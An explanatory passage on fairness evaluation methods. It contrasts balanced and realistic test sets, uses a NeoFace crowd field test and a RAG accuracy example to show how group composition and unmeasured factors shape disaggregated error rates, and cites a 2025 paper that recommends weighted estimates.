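A balanced test has enough people from each group to compare their error rates, but it does not show how many errors will occur in use. A realistic test reflects the actual users and conditions, but may include very few people from some groups. Combining the error rates from a balanced test with the group sizes in the real collection gives a projection of the number of errors to expect.

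An evaluator can only adjust for differences that they have measured. In the NeoFace test, volunteers walked through real crowds in London and Cardiff. On the busiest day, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 77% for volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% for taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of shorter volunteers. All the volunteers under 18 came that day, which may explain part of the lower TPIR for people under 21. A test on a balanced set of studio portraits would have missed the effect of height, and a study that recorded only age might have concluded that the algorithm was worse at recognising young faces.

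*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real-world disparities. The paper recommends that evaluators state their causal assumptions and use methods such as weighted performance estimates to account for differences between groups.

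For example, suppose a RAG system answers 90% of simple questions and 60% of complex ones correctly, whichever group asks them. If 20% of one group's questions are complex and 60% of another's are, the system will answer 84% of the first group's questions correctly and 72% of the second's. Weighting both groups to the same mix of questions removes the gap, which shows that the system is equally accurate for both on questions of the same complexity. The second group still gets wrong answers to 28% of its questions, so the evaluator should report the unweighted figures too.
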